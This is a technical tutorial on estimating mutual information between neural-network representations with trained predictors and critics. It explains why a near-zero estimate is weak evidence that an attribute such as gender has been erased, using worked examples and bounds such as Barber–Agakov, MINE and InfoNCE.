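# Estimating Mutual Information Between Learned Representations with a Neural Predictor, and What a Near-Zero Estimate Shows

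## Mutual information and claims that a representation no longer contains something

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two variables are statistically independent. Machine-learning researchers therefore use it to state the common claim that a neural network's internal activations no longer contain some piece of information, such as the gender of the person a text describes. They cannot calculate mutual information directly from the activations, so they usually train a second network to predict one variable from the other and estimate the mutual information from how well it predicts. This method can easily produce an estimate near zero, which is hard to interpret.

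A neural network computes its output in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers called a representation of the input. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes 768 numbers for each word or word fragment. Training determined how the model computes these numbers, and no engineer assigned a meaning to any of them. Asking whether gender is "in" the numbers therefore means asking whether, over many texts, their distribution differs between texts about women and texts about men.

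### Uncertainty in bits

The standard measure of uncertainty comes from the founding paper of information theory. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a quantity that varies smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and gives the same total when one choice is split into two successive ones. He showed that only one formula does all this, up to the choice of unit. It is the entropy,

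H(C) = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over the possible values c of the variable C. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.443 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is already certain has an entropy of zero.

Now suppose an observer learns a second variable, Z. For each value of Z there is some uncertainty left about C, and the average of what is left, weighted by how often each value of Z occurs, is the conditional entropy H(C | Z). Mutual information is the difference:

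I(Z; C) = H(C) − H(C | Z).

As a toy example of the arithmetic, let the representation Z be a single number that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and let C be a gender label with two values. Each cell gives the probability of one combination of Z and C.

| | Z = −1 | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Man | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

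Without knowing Z, the two labels are equally likely, so H(C) is 1 bit. If Z is −1 the text is certainly about a woman, and if Z is 1 it is certainly about a man, so no uncertainty remains. If Z is 0, which happens half the time, the labels are still equally likely and the full bit remains. H(C | Z) is therefore 0.5 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits, or about 0.35 nats. The best possible guesser, who knows this table, is right 75% of the time.

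The same number comes out of a second formula, which compares the real joint probabilities with those that would hold if the two variables had nothing to do with each other:

I(Z; C) = Σ p(z, c) log [ p(z, c) / (p(z) p(c)) ].

In the table, the cell for women with Z = −1 has probability 1/4, where independence would give 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 1 bit, so the cell contributes 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 bit. The cell for men with Z = 1 contributes the same amount. The two middle cells have a ratio of 1, so they and the empty cells add nothing, and the total is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 bits. This version is symmetric in the two variables, and it also works for continuous vectors when densities replace the probabilities.

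### Three properties

Arguments about whether information has been removed from a representation rely mainly on three facts about mutual information. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) states all three.

Mutual information is zero if and only if the variables are independent. Shannon made essentially the same point when he showed that knowing one variable never raises the average uncertainty about another, and leaves it unchanged only when the two are independent. Ordinary correlation, however, can be zero even when the variables are dependent. In the table, Z has zero correlation with its absolute value, although Z completely determines it.

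Processing a variable cannot increase its information about another. This is the data processing inequality: I(g(Z); C) ≤ I(Z; C) for any operation g that uses Z alone, with or without added randomness. Merging −1 and 0 in the toy representation lowers its mutual information with gender from 0.5 bits to about 0.31. Taking the absolute value instead, which merges −1 with 1, lowers it to exactly zero, because women and men alike then have a 1 half the time and a 0 half the time. No later step that uses only the absolute value can recover the lost half bit, so a true zero would be a strong result.

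Applying an invertible map to either variable leaves their mutual information unchanged. For example, renaming the values −1, 0 and 1 as 40, 7 and −2 has no effect on it, because the renaming can be reversed. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Beyond Normal* for every continuous map that never sends two points to the same place, including maps into a space of higher dimension. So a procedure that scrambles a representation reversibly erases no information about an attribute, however hard it makes the attribute to find. A different quantity, usable information, does take the difficulty of extraction into account. Czyż and colleagues also warn that estimates from finite samples are not invariant, even though the true value is.

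Mutual information with a label cannot exceed the label's entropy. A two-valued attribute therefore allows at most one bit, and the 4,000 image classes in an example from Czyż and colleagues allow at most log 4,000, or about 8.3 nats. Mutual information between two continuous vectors has no such ceiling, and it is infinite if one vector contains an exact copy of a continuous coordinate of the other.

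### Samples without the distribution

The toy calculation was easy because the table gave the probabilities. For real activations the probabilities are unknown, so a researcher has to estimate the mutual information from a sample, perhaps 100,000 texts with their representations and labels.

Building the table by counting fails when the representation has many coordinates. Suppose it has 300, and we cut each into two ranges, high and low. The table then has 2³⁰⁰ columns, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. Unless the activations cluster heavily, nearly every text sits alone in its column. A column with a single text appears to determine that text's gender perfectly, so the counted conditional entropy is near zero and the counted mutual information is near the full bit. Labels assigned by coin toss would give the same result. Counting also fails in much smaller spaces. With 10,000 samples, Czyż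 and colleagues found histogram estimators unworkable once the two variables had four or more dimensions in total.

Neural estimators avoid counting by fitting a smooth function to the sample, so they rely on the dependence having some regular shape. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports reliable estimates on synthetic data with 500 dimensions and as few as 256 samples, when a few hidden dimensions account for the dependence. This is encouraging, but someone auditing a real model does not know in advance whether that condition holds.

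### Where researchers want the value to be small

The most direct case is concept erasure, which aims to change a representation so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from it, while keeping the rest useful. A typical application is a system that infers a person's profession from a biography and should not rely on gender. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) requires the erased representations to have the same distribution for every value of the attribute, which is equivalent to I(f(X); C) = 0, where X is the original representation, f is the erasure function and C is the attribute. Saillenfest notes that a constant function meets this requirement, since it maps every input to the same point. A second requirement is therefore that the original can be recovered from the erased representation and the attribute together. Taking the absolute value in the toy table satisfies both requirements,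 because it makes women and men indistinguishable, but a 1 and the label "woman" together still identify the original value as −1.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, pose nearly the same problem, which is to keep as much information about the input as possible while making the representation independent of the attribute. Their summary of earlier work shows why the wording of a removal claim matters. Linear erasure methods have proofs that apply only to linear predictors, and a nonlinear predictor can often recover the attribute. Nonlinear methods do better in experiments but mostly lack proofs, so a user cannot tell whether the attribute is gone or only harder to recover. Simai and colleagues prove a guarantee for their own method, assuming that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. The guarantee covers representations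 that reach exact independence and perfect reconstruction, which they say training on finite data may not achieve. For any particular trained model, their evidence of erasure is therefore still empirical and comes from dependence tests on held-out data and from nonlinear predictors.

In other work both variables are vectors. Sanchez, Serrurier and Ortner (2019), in *Learning Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information Estimation*, trained networks on pairs of images that shared some content, such as the same handwritten digit on a colored background and in colored ink. One code, of 64 numbers, was meant to hold what the images share (the digit), and another, of 8 numbers, what is particular to each (the color). Ideally, the shared code S and the exclusive code E would have I(S; E) = 0. To approach this, they trained a discriminator to tell genuine pairs of codes from pairs in which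 the exclusive codes had been shuffled among images, and trained the encoder to make the two kinds of pair hard to tell apart. Shuffling removes any dependence between the codes without changing the distribution of either. They chose this adversarial method because the kind of estimator that had worked well for increasing mutual information failed to converge when they used it to reduce mutual information.

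The goal of machine unlearning is to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. *CRFU* (2025) describes an ideal unlearned representation Z as one with I(Xₑ; Z) = 0 and I(Yₑ; Z) = 0, where Xₑ and Yₑ are the inputs and labels to forget. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) states the goal more generally as reducing the mutual information between a variable chosen for auditing and whatever the model should forget.

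Zero mutual information between a model's features and the label of a forgotten class may be the wrong standard for unlearning. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) examined methods that push a model's accuracy on a forgotten class of images almost to zero. A linear predictor trained on the model's frozen internal features brought that accuracy back to a high level. The same thing happened with a model trained from the start without the class, so the recovery does not prove that the unlearned model kept traces of the forgotten images. Presumably the features learned for the other classes also separate the missing one. Independence between features and class label is thus a stricter standard than never having trained on the class, and researchers who claim unlearning need to say which of the two they mean.

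Concept bottleneck models raise a conditional version of the question. Such a model predicts a set of human-readable concepts from an image, one from each designated component of its representation, and bases its final answer on those components. This lets a person inspect a concept and correct it. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that a component which predicts its concept well may also contain much other information, in the worst case the entire input. Because a component Zⱼ must be informative about its concept Cⱼ, they don't require it to be independent of the input X. They require I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0, which means that among inputs that agree on the concept, the component carries no further information about the input.

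Researchers call a violation of this condition leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form, task leakage, as the case where the learned version of a concept has more mutual information with the final answer than the true concept label has. This is a violation because, by the data processing inequality, a component that depended on the input only through its concept could not have more mutual information with the answer than the concept itself has.

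### What a predictor's success or failure proves

All four aims are statements of independence, and the usual way to test them is to train a predictor. Success in that test is more conclusive than failure because of the data processing inequality. A predictor's guesses are computed from the representation, so they cannot have more mutual information with the attribute than the representation has. If the guesses match the attribute on fresh data more often than chance would explain, the representation must contain information about it, however crude the predictor is, and the predictor's loss gives a lower bound on how much. If the guesses bear no relation to the attribute, the inequality implies only that the mutual information is at least zero, which is true of any two variables.

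*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines encoding so that it depends only on the representation and the target, while decodability also depends on which predictors are allowed and how much error is tolerable. The paper proves that encoding does not guarantee decodability. For example, the toy table holds half a bit about gender, but every predictor is wrong at least a quarter of the time, so an auditor who required 80% accuracy before reporting that gender was present would report nothing.

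A predictor's success also needs careful interpretation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses predictors, tested by Levinstein and Herrmann, that had seemed to locate a representation of truth in a language model but did poorly on negated statements. They had probably learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training examples. Such a predictor still shows that the representation is statistically related to truth in data like those examples, which is enough to refute a claim that the information was removed.

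When every predictor fails, the same paper calls the result "strong (though defeasible) evidence" of absence. How strong the evidence is depends on what the researcher tried, and more data will not always help. On the toy table, a predictor that first takes the absolute value of Z would do no better than chance even with a billion samples, although the mutual information would still be half a bit.

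## From a predictor's loss to a lower bound

A short calculation turns the loss of any predictor, good or bad, into a lower bound on mutual information. Let X be the predictor's input, usually a representation, and let Y be the target. For each value x, the predictor outputs a probability distribution q(y | x) over the possible targets. Its loss on one example is −ln q(y | x), where y is the target that occurred, so a confident wrong answer gives a large loss. The expected cross-entropy, CE(q), is the average of this loss over the true distribution of pairs (x, y). Researchers estimate it with the average loss on held-out data.

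### The bound and its gap

Mutual information equals H(Y) − H(Y | X). The hard part is H(Y | X), because it depends on the true conditional distribution p(y | x), and a researcher has only q. To find out what it costs to use q instead, fix one value x and write the predictor's expected loss there as two sums:

−Σ p(y | x) ln q(y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x) + Σ p(y | x) ln [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ].

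The sum that contains only p is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X = x. The sum that contains the ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from p to q. In general,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / q(y) ],

with an integral in place of the sum when y is continuous. It is the average extra loss from predicting with q when the outcomes follow p. It is never negative: since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the sum of p ln(q/p) is at most the sum of q − p, which is zero because each distribution adds up to 1. It equals zero only if q and p are the same distribution.

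Averaging over all values of X shows that CE(q) is H(Y | X) plus the average KL divergence. Putting this into the definition of mutual information gives

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − CE(q) + E[ KL( p(· | X) ‖ q(· | X) ) ] ≥ H(Y) − CE(q).

This is the Barber–Agakov bound. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, used it to design encoders that send as much information as possible through a noisy channel, and pointed out that the bound is exact when q equals the true conditional distribution. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, wrote out the gap as the average KL divergence.

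Four predictors for the toy table in the previous section show how the gap varies. The true mutual information is 0.5, and all values are in bits.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true conditional probabilities | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cautious: 75% for the right label at Z = −1 and Z = 1, even odds at 0 | 75% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Based on the absolute value of Z: even odds always | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
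| Overconfident: 99% "woman" at −1 and 0, 99% "man" at 1 | 75% | 1.67 | −0.67 | 1.17 |

The overconfident predictor's bound is below zero, even though no predictor could be right more often. A negative bound is correct but useless, since mutual information is never negative. It usually means that the predictor's probabilities are poor. A researcher who rounds it up to zero and reports that the information is gone has misread it.

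Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, apply the same identity to predictors of grammatical labels. They note that a low loss can come from a representation rich in information or from a predictor that fits the true conditional distribution closely. Removal claims are affected more by the opposite case, where a loss close to H(Y) can come from a representation that contains little about Y or from a predictor that is far from p. We cannot tell which from the loss alone, because computing the KL term requires knowing p.

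### When the target is a label

H(Y) is easy to obtain when Y is a label. Suppose an auditor trains a predictor of a binary attribute on a balanced dataset, so that H(Y) is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and measures a held-out cross-entropy of 0.680 nats. The lower bound on the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.680 = 0.013 nats. Multiplying by 1.443 converts this to 0.019 bits, or about 2% of the label's 1 bit of entropy.

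The estimate is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so it is sensitive to small errors in either. An error of 0.01 nats is only 1.5% of the loss, but it would move the estimate to 0.003 or 0.023 nats. Using the wrong value for H(Y) can cause a larger error. If 90% of the examples have one label, H(Y) is 0.325 nats, and a predictor that always outputs 90% and 10% reaches exactly that loss without using X. An auditor who subtracted this loss from 0.693, the entropy of two equally common labels, would report 0.368 nats when the correct estimate is zero. The loss must also come from held-out data, because memorization can push the training loss below H(Y | X), which would make the estimate larger than the true mutual information.

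### When the target is a number

For a continuous target, differential entropy replaces entropy: h(Y) = −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy. It can be negative, and it depends on the units. Measuring a length in millimeters instead of meters adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to both the differential entropy and the predictor's cross-entropy, so their difference does not change.

A Gaussian target with variance σ² has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²). Let the predictor output a Gaussian whose mean m(x) is its best guess and whose variance s² is the same for every x. Its expected loss is

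½ ln(2πs²) + MSE / (2s²),

where MSE is the mean squared error of the guess. The best choice of s² is the MSE itself, which makes the loss ½ ln(2πe · MSE). Subtracting this from the entropy leaves ½ ln(σ² / MSE). Since R², the share of the target's variance that the predictor explains, is 1 − MSE/σ², the bound becomes

I(X; Y) ≥ −½ ln(1 − R²).

An R² of 0.10 therefore gives a lower bound of 0.053 nats, or 0.076 bits. When R² is small, the bound in nats is roughly half of R², so an R² of 0.01 gives about 0.005 nats.

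Only the target has to be Gaussian. X can have any distribution, and m(x) can be a deep network. If the errors are not Gaussian, or if their size varies with x, the bound still holds but has a gap, which can be arbitrarily large. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes a pair in which one variable is a standard Gaussian and the other is the same number with its sign flipped with probability 1/2. Each variable is Gaussian, but the two are not jointly Gaussian, and the paper states that the closed Gaussian expression is exact only for jointly Gaussian variables. Their correlation is zero and the best guess of one from the other is always zero, so the formula gives 0 nats. But each variable determines the absolute value of the other exactly, so their mutual information is infinite.

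### Where the R² formula stops being a bound

For targets that are not Gaussian, −½ ln(1 − R²) can exceed the true mutual information. Suppose B is a fair coin flip with values −1 and 1, and X and Y are each B plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.0101. A predictor that outputs the sign of X explains 99% of the variance of Y, so the formula gives −½ ln(0.01) = 2.30 nats. But X and Y are related only through B, so by the data processing inequality their mutual information is at most the entropy of B, 0.693 nats.

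The error is in the target's entropy, H(Y). The Gaussian has the largest differential entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so using the Gaussian value for any other target overestimates H(Y). In this example, Y has two narrow peaks and an entropy of about −0.19 nats, while a Gaussian with the same variance would have an entropy of 1.42 nats. Subtracting the predictor's cross-entropy of −0.88 nats from the real entropy gives 0.69 nats, which is correct.

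Foster and Grassberger (2010) wrote *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* to correct this mistake in an earlier article that Grassberger co-authored. The article had claimed that a given covariance implies a lower bound for any distributions. In their counterexample, which is more extreme than the coin, both variables equal 1 with probability 1 − ε and otherwise come from independent narrow Gaussians around 0. As the Gaussians narrow, the correlation approaches 1 and the formula grows without limit. The true value never exceeds the entropy of which case occurs, which is 0.056 nats for ε = 0.01. Foster and Grassberger consider such data unlikely in practice except for outliers. An activation that takes an extreme value on 1% of inputs would be such an outlier, so it is worth checking the histogram of raw activations before relying on a high R².

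Invertible maps don't change mutual information, so a researcher can repair the formula by transforming the target. Foster and Grassberger replace both variables by their ranks, which makes each distribution uniform, and compute the bound for uniform variables. A rank correlation of 0.31, for example, implies at least 0.05 nats. With a neural predictor, it is simpler to map the target's ranks onto the quantiles of a Gaussian and then use the R² formula. In the coin example, the transformed target is Gaussian, and its sign nearly always matches the sign of X. The best prediction then explains 2/π, or 64%, of its variance, and the formula gives 0.51 nats, a valid lower bound on the true 0.69.

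### When the target is itself a representation

Some removal claims concern two vectors, such as the shared and exclusive image codes of Sanchez and colleagues. The derivation is the same, but q(y | x) must be a density over vectors, and the form of that density largely determines how far the bound falls below the true mutual information.

The usual choice is again a Gaussian, with a mean vector m(x) and a covariance matrix Σ(x) that describes how the errors in different coordinates vary together. Apart from a constant, the loss is half of

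(y − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − m) + ln det Σ.

Barber and Agakov note that when the encoding is nearly noiseless, training with a constant diagonal covariance amounts to minimizing the squared reconstruction error. They add that this is generally a suboptimal way to maximize information. A network trained on squared error alone therefore corresponds to a predictor that treats errors in different coordinates as unrelated.

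How much this matters depends on the correlations within the target. Suppose U, X and N are independent standard Gaussians, and the target has two coordinates, Y₁ = U and Y₂ = U + 0.1X + 0.1N. The difference between the coordinates is 0.1(X + N), which gives X plus noise of equal variance, so the mutual information between X and the target is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347 nats. Three calculations that seem equally reasonable give very different answers, even with unlimited data.

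| Calculation | Result in nats |
|---|---|
| R² formula for each coordinate, added up | 0.005 |
| True entropy of Y, minus the loss of a Gaussian with diagonal covariance | −1.96 |
| True entropy of Y, minus the loss of a Gaussian with full covariance | 0.347 |

An auditor who added up the estimates for each coordinate would report almost nothing. Adding can also overstate the mutual information. If the target consists of 100 nearly identical coordinates, each predictable with an R² of 0.10, the sum is 5.3 nats, but most of that is the same 0.053 nats counted 100 times. The sum is therefore neither a lower bound nor an upper bound.

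A full covariance matrix is enough for this example because everything in it is Gaussian. For other shapes, a more general method is to predict the coordinates one at a time and to give the predictor the earlier coordinates as well as x:

q(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) · q(y₂ | x, y₁) · q(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Every joint distribution can be factorized in this way, so the factorization is exact. In the example, Y₂ has a remaining variance of 0.02 given Y₁, and 0.01 given both Y₁ and X, which again yields ½ ln 2. It takes less computation to leave out the earlier coordinates and make q(y | x) a product of separate terms q(yᵢ | x). Barber and Agakov did this for mobile phone signals, where a receiver has to recover one bit from each of M users. Their bound was looser than it might have been, but it stayed valid because the bits were independent and uniform, which fixes their joint entropy at exactly M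 bits.

Since mutual information is symmetric, the researcher can choose which variable to predict. Both directions give valid lower bounds on the same quantity, but one bound can be much closer to it than the other. For a gender label and a 768-dimensional representation, predicting the label is easier because it takes one probability, while predicting the representation takes a density over 768 dimensions. Poole and colleagues mention video as a case where such a density is particularly hard to build. With two vectors, it is usually better to predict the smaller one, for example the 8-number exclusive code from the 64-number shared code. The better direction also depends on the shape of the relation. If Y is X² plus a little noise, with X symmetric around zero, a network can predict Y from X very well. In the other direction, each value of Y leaves two possible values of X, one positive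 and one negative, and a predictor that outputs a single Gaussian of fixed width detects no relation. The researcher can try both directions and keep the larger bound, provided that they choose the direction on different data from the final estimate.

### An unknown entropy and the difference-of-entropies estimator

So far, we have calculated the entropy of a vector target from its known distribution. The distribution of learned activations is unknown, so the Barber–Agakov bound generally cannot be evaluated, as Poole and colleagues point out. They add that it still allows comparisons. If an auditor predicts the same target from a representation before and after erasure, H(Y) cancels, so the rise in loss estimates how much information the erasure removed. This works only if the gap between the loss and the true conditional entropy is about the same in both cases. An erasure that makes information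 harder to extract without removing it will also raise the loss.

The obvious remedy is to estimate H(Y) with a second model. This model, r(y), learns the distribution of the target without receiving X, and its cross-entropy takes the place of the entropy:

Î = CE(r) − CE(q).

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proposed this difference-of-entropies estimator. By the same identity as before, the cross-entropy of r is H(Y) plus the KL divergence from the true distribution of Y to r. The estimate is therefore

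Î = I(X; Y) + KL( p(y) ‖ r(y) ) − E[ KL( p(· | X) ‖ q(· | X) ) ].

Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy. Any excess in CE(q) lowers the estimate, which is why the original bound held, but any excess in CE(r) raises it. Î can therefore be too low or too high, depending on which model fits worse. Suppose the true value is 0.5 nats, CE(r) exceeds its entropy by 0.1 nats, and CE(q) exceeds its entropy by 0.6 nats. The estimate is then zero. If the two excesses were swapped, it would be 1.0 nats. McAllester and Stratos state that their estimator guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound.

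McAllester and Stratos defend the estimator on the practical grounds that the sample average of a bounded loss approaches its expectation at a rate of 1/√N even when the entropy is large, whereas sample size limits guaranteed lower bounds. In their tests on 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, the estimator gave 4.19 nats for a true value of 4.13, 18.38 for 18.41, and 104.18 for 106.29. The lower-bound methods they tried fell far short on the two larger values. These results are best cases because McAllester and Stratos tuned every method to come as close as possible to the known answer. Even so, one of the estimator's three values was too high and two were too low.

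A test on text is more relevant to removal claims. McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. When the articles and sentences were randomly re-paired, so that the true value was zero, the estimates were −2.38 and −2.64 bits. They regard these as close to zero, and they are small compared with 120 bits. But an error of 2.4 bits is large for an auditor who wants to rule out a leak, because it is more than twice the maximum entropy of a binary attribute.

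Giving r and q the same architecture makes their errors more likely to cancel. Ni and Lotz (2025) use a single network for both in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*. It is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns a complicated density into a Gaussian, and it processes the coordinates in order. The network models the target given the other variable when all its connections are active, and the target alone when the connections from the other variable are set to zero. Training alternates between the two modes, and the estimate is the difference between their losses. Shared weights make it plausible that both losses are too high by similar amounts, but they don't guarantee it.

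Coarsening the target restores a valid lower bound. The auditor can fix 16 cluster centers on the training data and replace each target vector with the index of its nearest center. This index G is a function of Y, so I(X; G) ≤ I(X; Y). Its entropy is at most ln 16, or 2.77 nats, and the auditor can estimate it well from the cluster frequencies. The task is again to predict a label. McAllester and Stratos prove that the mutual information of two continuous variables is the supremum of the mutual information between their discretized versions, over all ways of dividing both into cells. A coarse division may miss most of the information. Another family of estimators avoids estimating H(Y) by training a critic on genuine and re-paired examples.

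### Deterministic representations and the choice of noise

The mutual information itself may also be infinite. A trained network usually computes its activations without randomness, so a later layer is an exact function of an earlier one. Given the earlier layer, the later one has no spread, so its conditional differential entropy is minus infinity. This corresponds to R² approaching 1 in the R² formula, where the result grows without limit. An R² of 0.99 gives 2.3 nats, 0.9999 gives 4.6 and 0.999999 gives 6.9. Mutual information is also infinite between two separate codes of one image that share an exact continuous coordinate.

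A dispute about how networks learn brought this problem to wide attention. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network's hidden layers first gain information about the input during training and then lose it, and they linked this decline to good performance on new data. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the finding with the original code, which sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins. That network used tanh units, whose output flattens out near −1 and 1. As the weights grew, more activations landed in the outermost bins, and the binned information decreased. The decline did not appear when Saxe and colleagues trained networks with the more common ReLU units, which do not flatten out for large inputs. It also disappeared from most layers of the tanh network when they spaced the bins more finely near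 the two ends. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen likewise found that different binning methods give qualitatively different results.

The true mutual information had not declined. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, show that for a deterministic network with tanh or similar units, the mutual information is infinite if the input is continuous and constant if the input can take only finitely many values. The disputed experiments used 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the constant was ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, for practically any setting of the weights. Their binned curves rise toward this value as the bins shrink. They conclude that the coarser bins had measured how tightly the activations cluster.

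Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, describes how much such estimates can vary. If an auditor treats a dataset of 100,000 texts as the whole distribution, and each text has its own activation vector, then the mutual information between texts and activations is ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats. The estimate is close to that value when the bins are very small, and falls to zero when they are so large that all the vectors fall into one. If the auditor instead adds noise to the activations before estimating, the estimate depends on the width of the noise in the same way.

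A near-zero value can therefore be an artifact of scale. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Dividing the first weight by c and multiplying the second by c leaves the output unchanged. If the input is standard Gaussian, the first weight starts at 1, and noise of variance 0.1 is added to the hidden value, then the mutual information between the input and the noisy hidden value is ½ ln(1 + 10/c²). This is 1.20 nats for c = 1, 0.05 for c = 10 and 0.0005 for c = 100. The rescaling itself removes no information, because multiplying the hidden value by c reverses it.

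An audit for gender needs no added noise, because the label's entropy keeps the mutual information finite. When both variables are continuous, a researcher can build noise into the network. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during training and use, which makes the mutual information finite and a property of the system. A network classifying handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and about 2,200 at 0.5, so moderate noise barely reduced accuracy. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with adding noise or binning only during measurement. Saxe and colleagues explain that the measured values then need not obey the data processing inequality from layer to layer, and that rescaling a layer changes them.

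When noise exists only in the measurement, a value reliably above zero still shows that the original representations are dependent, because adding independent noise to Y cannot make I(X; Y + noise) exceed I(X; Y). A value near zero applies only to details coarser than the noise. Anyone reporting such a value for two continuous representations should give the width of the noise or of the bins relative to the spread of each coordinate, and say whether the deployed model runs with that noise. Repeating the estimate with less noise also helps. In the linear network with c = 100, reducing the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.00001 raises the value from 0.0005 nats to 1.20 nats.

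## Choosing an estimator

When the target is a label, an auditor needs only a classifier and the bound in the previous section. The choice is harder when the target is another representation, whose entropy is unknown. The alternative to a predictor is then a critic, a network that takes a pair (x, y) and outputs a single score f(x, y). Training raises the scores of genuine pairs and lowers those of randomly re-matched pairs. The critic only has to capture what the two variables share, whereas a predictor has to model everything about the target, including the parts unrelated to x.

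### Three bounds from one critic

Poole and colleagues derive the critic bounds from the Barber–Agakov bound by turning the critic into a predictor:

q(y | x) = p(y) exp f(x, y) / Z(x).

This predictor starts from the overall frequency of each target and raises it where the score is high. Z(x) is the average of exp f(x, y) over all targets, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the Barber–Agakov bound, the average of ln p(y) then cancels H(Y), so the researcher never has to estimate the entropy. This leaves

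I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[ f(x, y) ] − E[ ln Z(x) ],

where E_true is the average over genuine pairs. If the target is a two-valued label, Z(x) has only two terms, and the critic is just a classifier written differently. For a vector target, Z(x) is an average over every possible target, separately for each x. The three common estimators differ in how they avoid computing it.

MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound. This replaces the average of the logarithm with the logarithm of the average, which is never smaller:

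I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[ f(x, y) ] − ln E_mix[ exp f(x, y) ].

E_mix is the average over re-matched pairs. The NWJ bound, which takes its name from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the logarithm with the inequality ln z ≤ z/e:

I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[ f(x, y) ] − (1/e) E_mix[ exp f(x, y) ].

InfoNCE, from van den Oord and colleagues, works with a batch of K genuine pairs. Each xᵢ has K candidate targets, of which one is its true partner, and the bound is

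I(X; Y) ≥ E[ (1/K) Σᵢ ln ( exp f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ, yⱼ) ) ) ].

The InfoNCE estimate equals ln K minus the cross-entropy of picking the true partner out of K candidates. InfoNCE is therefore a prediction task whose target, the position of the true partner, is uniform over K positions and so has entropy ln K.

All three critics approximate the log ratio L(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ], whose average over genuine pairs is the mutual information. Each critic may also include an added term, and the kind of term allowed differs among the three.

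| Estimator | Best possible score | Reading if every pair gets the same score |
|---|---|---|
| MINE | L plus any constant | 0 |
| NWJ | L plus exactly 1 | 0 if that score is 1, otherwise negative |
| InfoNCE | L plus anything that depends only on x | 0 |

In the toy table of gender and Z, the best MINE critic scores the two informative combinations ln 2, the combinations with Z = 0 at 0, and the combinations that never occur very negative. Genuine pairs then have an average score of 0.347 nats. The average of exp f over re-matched pairs is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the estimate is 0.347 nats, which is correct.

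The last column of the table matters most for claims that information has been removed. A critic that has learned nothing gives every pair the same score, and MINE and InfoNCE then return exactly zero. With a constant critic, training pushes the NWJ estimate to zero as well. So all three estimators can return zero either because the variables are independent or because training failed.

MINE also has a flaw when a researcher computes it from a sample. The logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average, so subtracting it gives an estimate that is slightly too high. Poole and colleagues point out that the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The repair is simple. For any positive number a that the researcher fixes beforehand,

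I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[ f(x, y) ] − E_mix[ exp f(x, y) ] / a − ln a + 1.

NWJ is the case a = e. A researcher can train a critic with MINE, set a to the average of exp f on validation data, and evaluate this formula on the final held-out data.

### Limits on large values

An InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed ln K, where K is the number of candidates, because the numerator in its formula is also one of the K terms averaged in the denominator. With 512 candidates, this limit is 6.24 nats. Raising it takes much more computation because a batch of K pairs needs K² scores. The limit has almost no effect when dependence is weak. The best critic's estimate is then about 1 − 1/K of the true value, so even with 64 candidates it is less than 2% too low.

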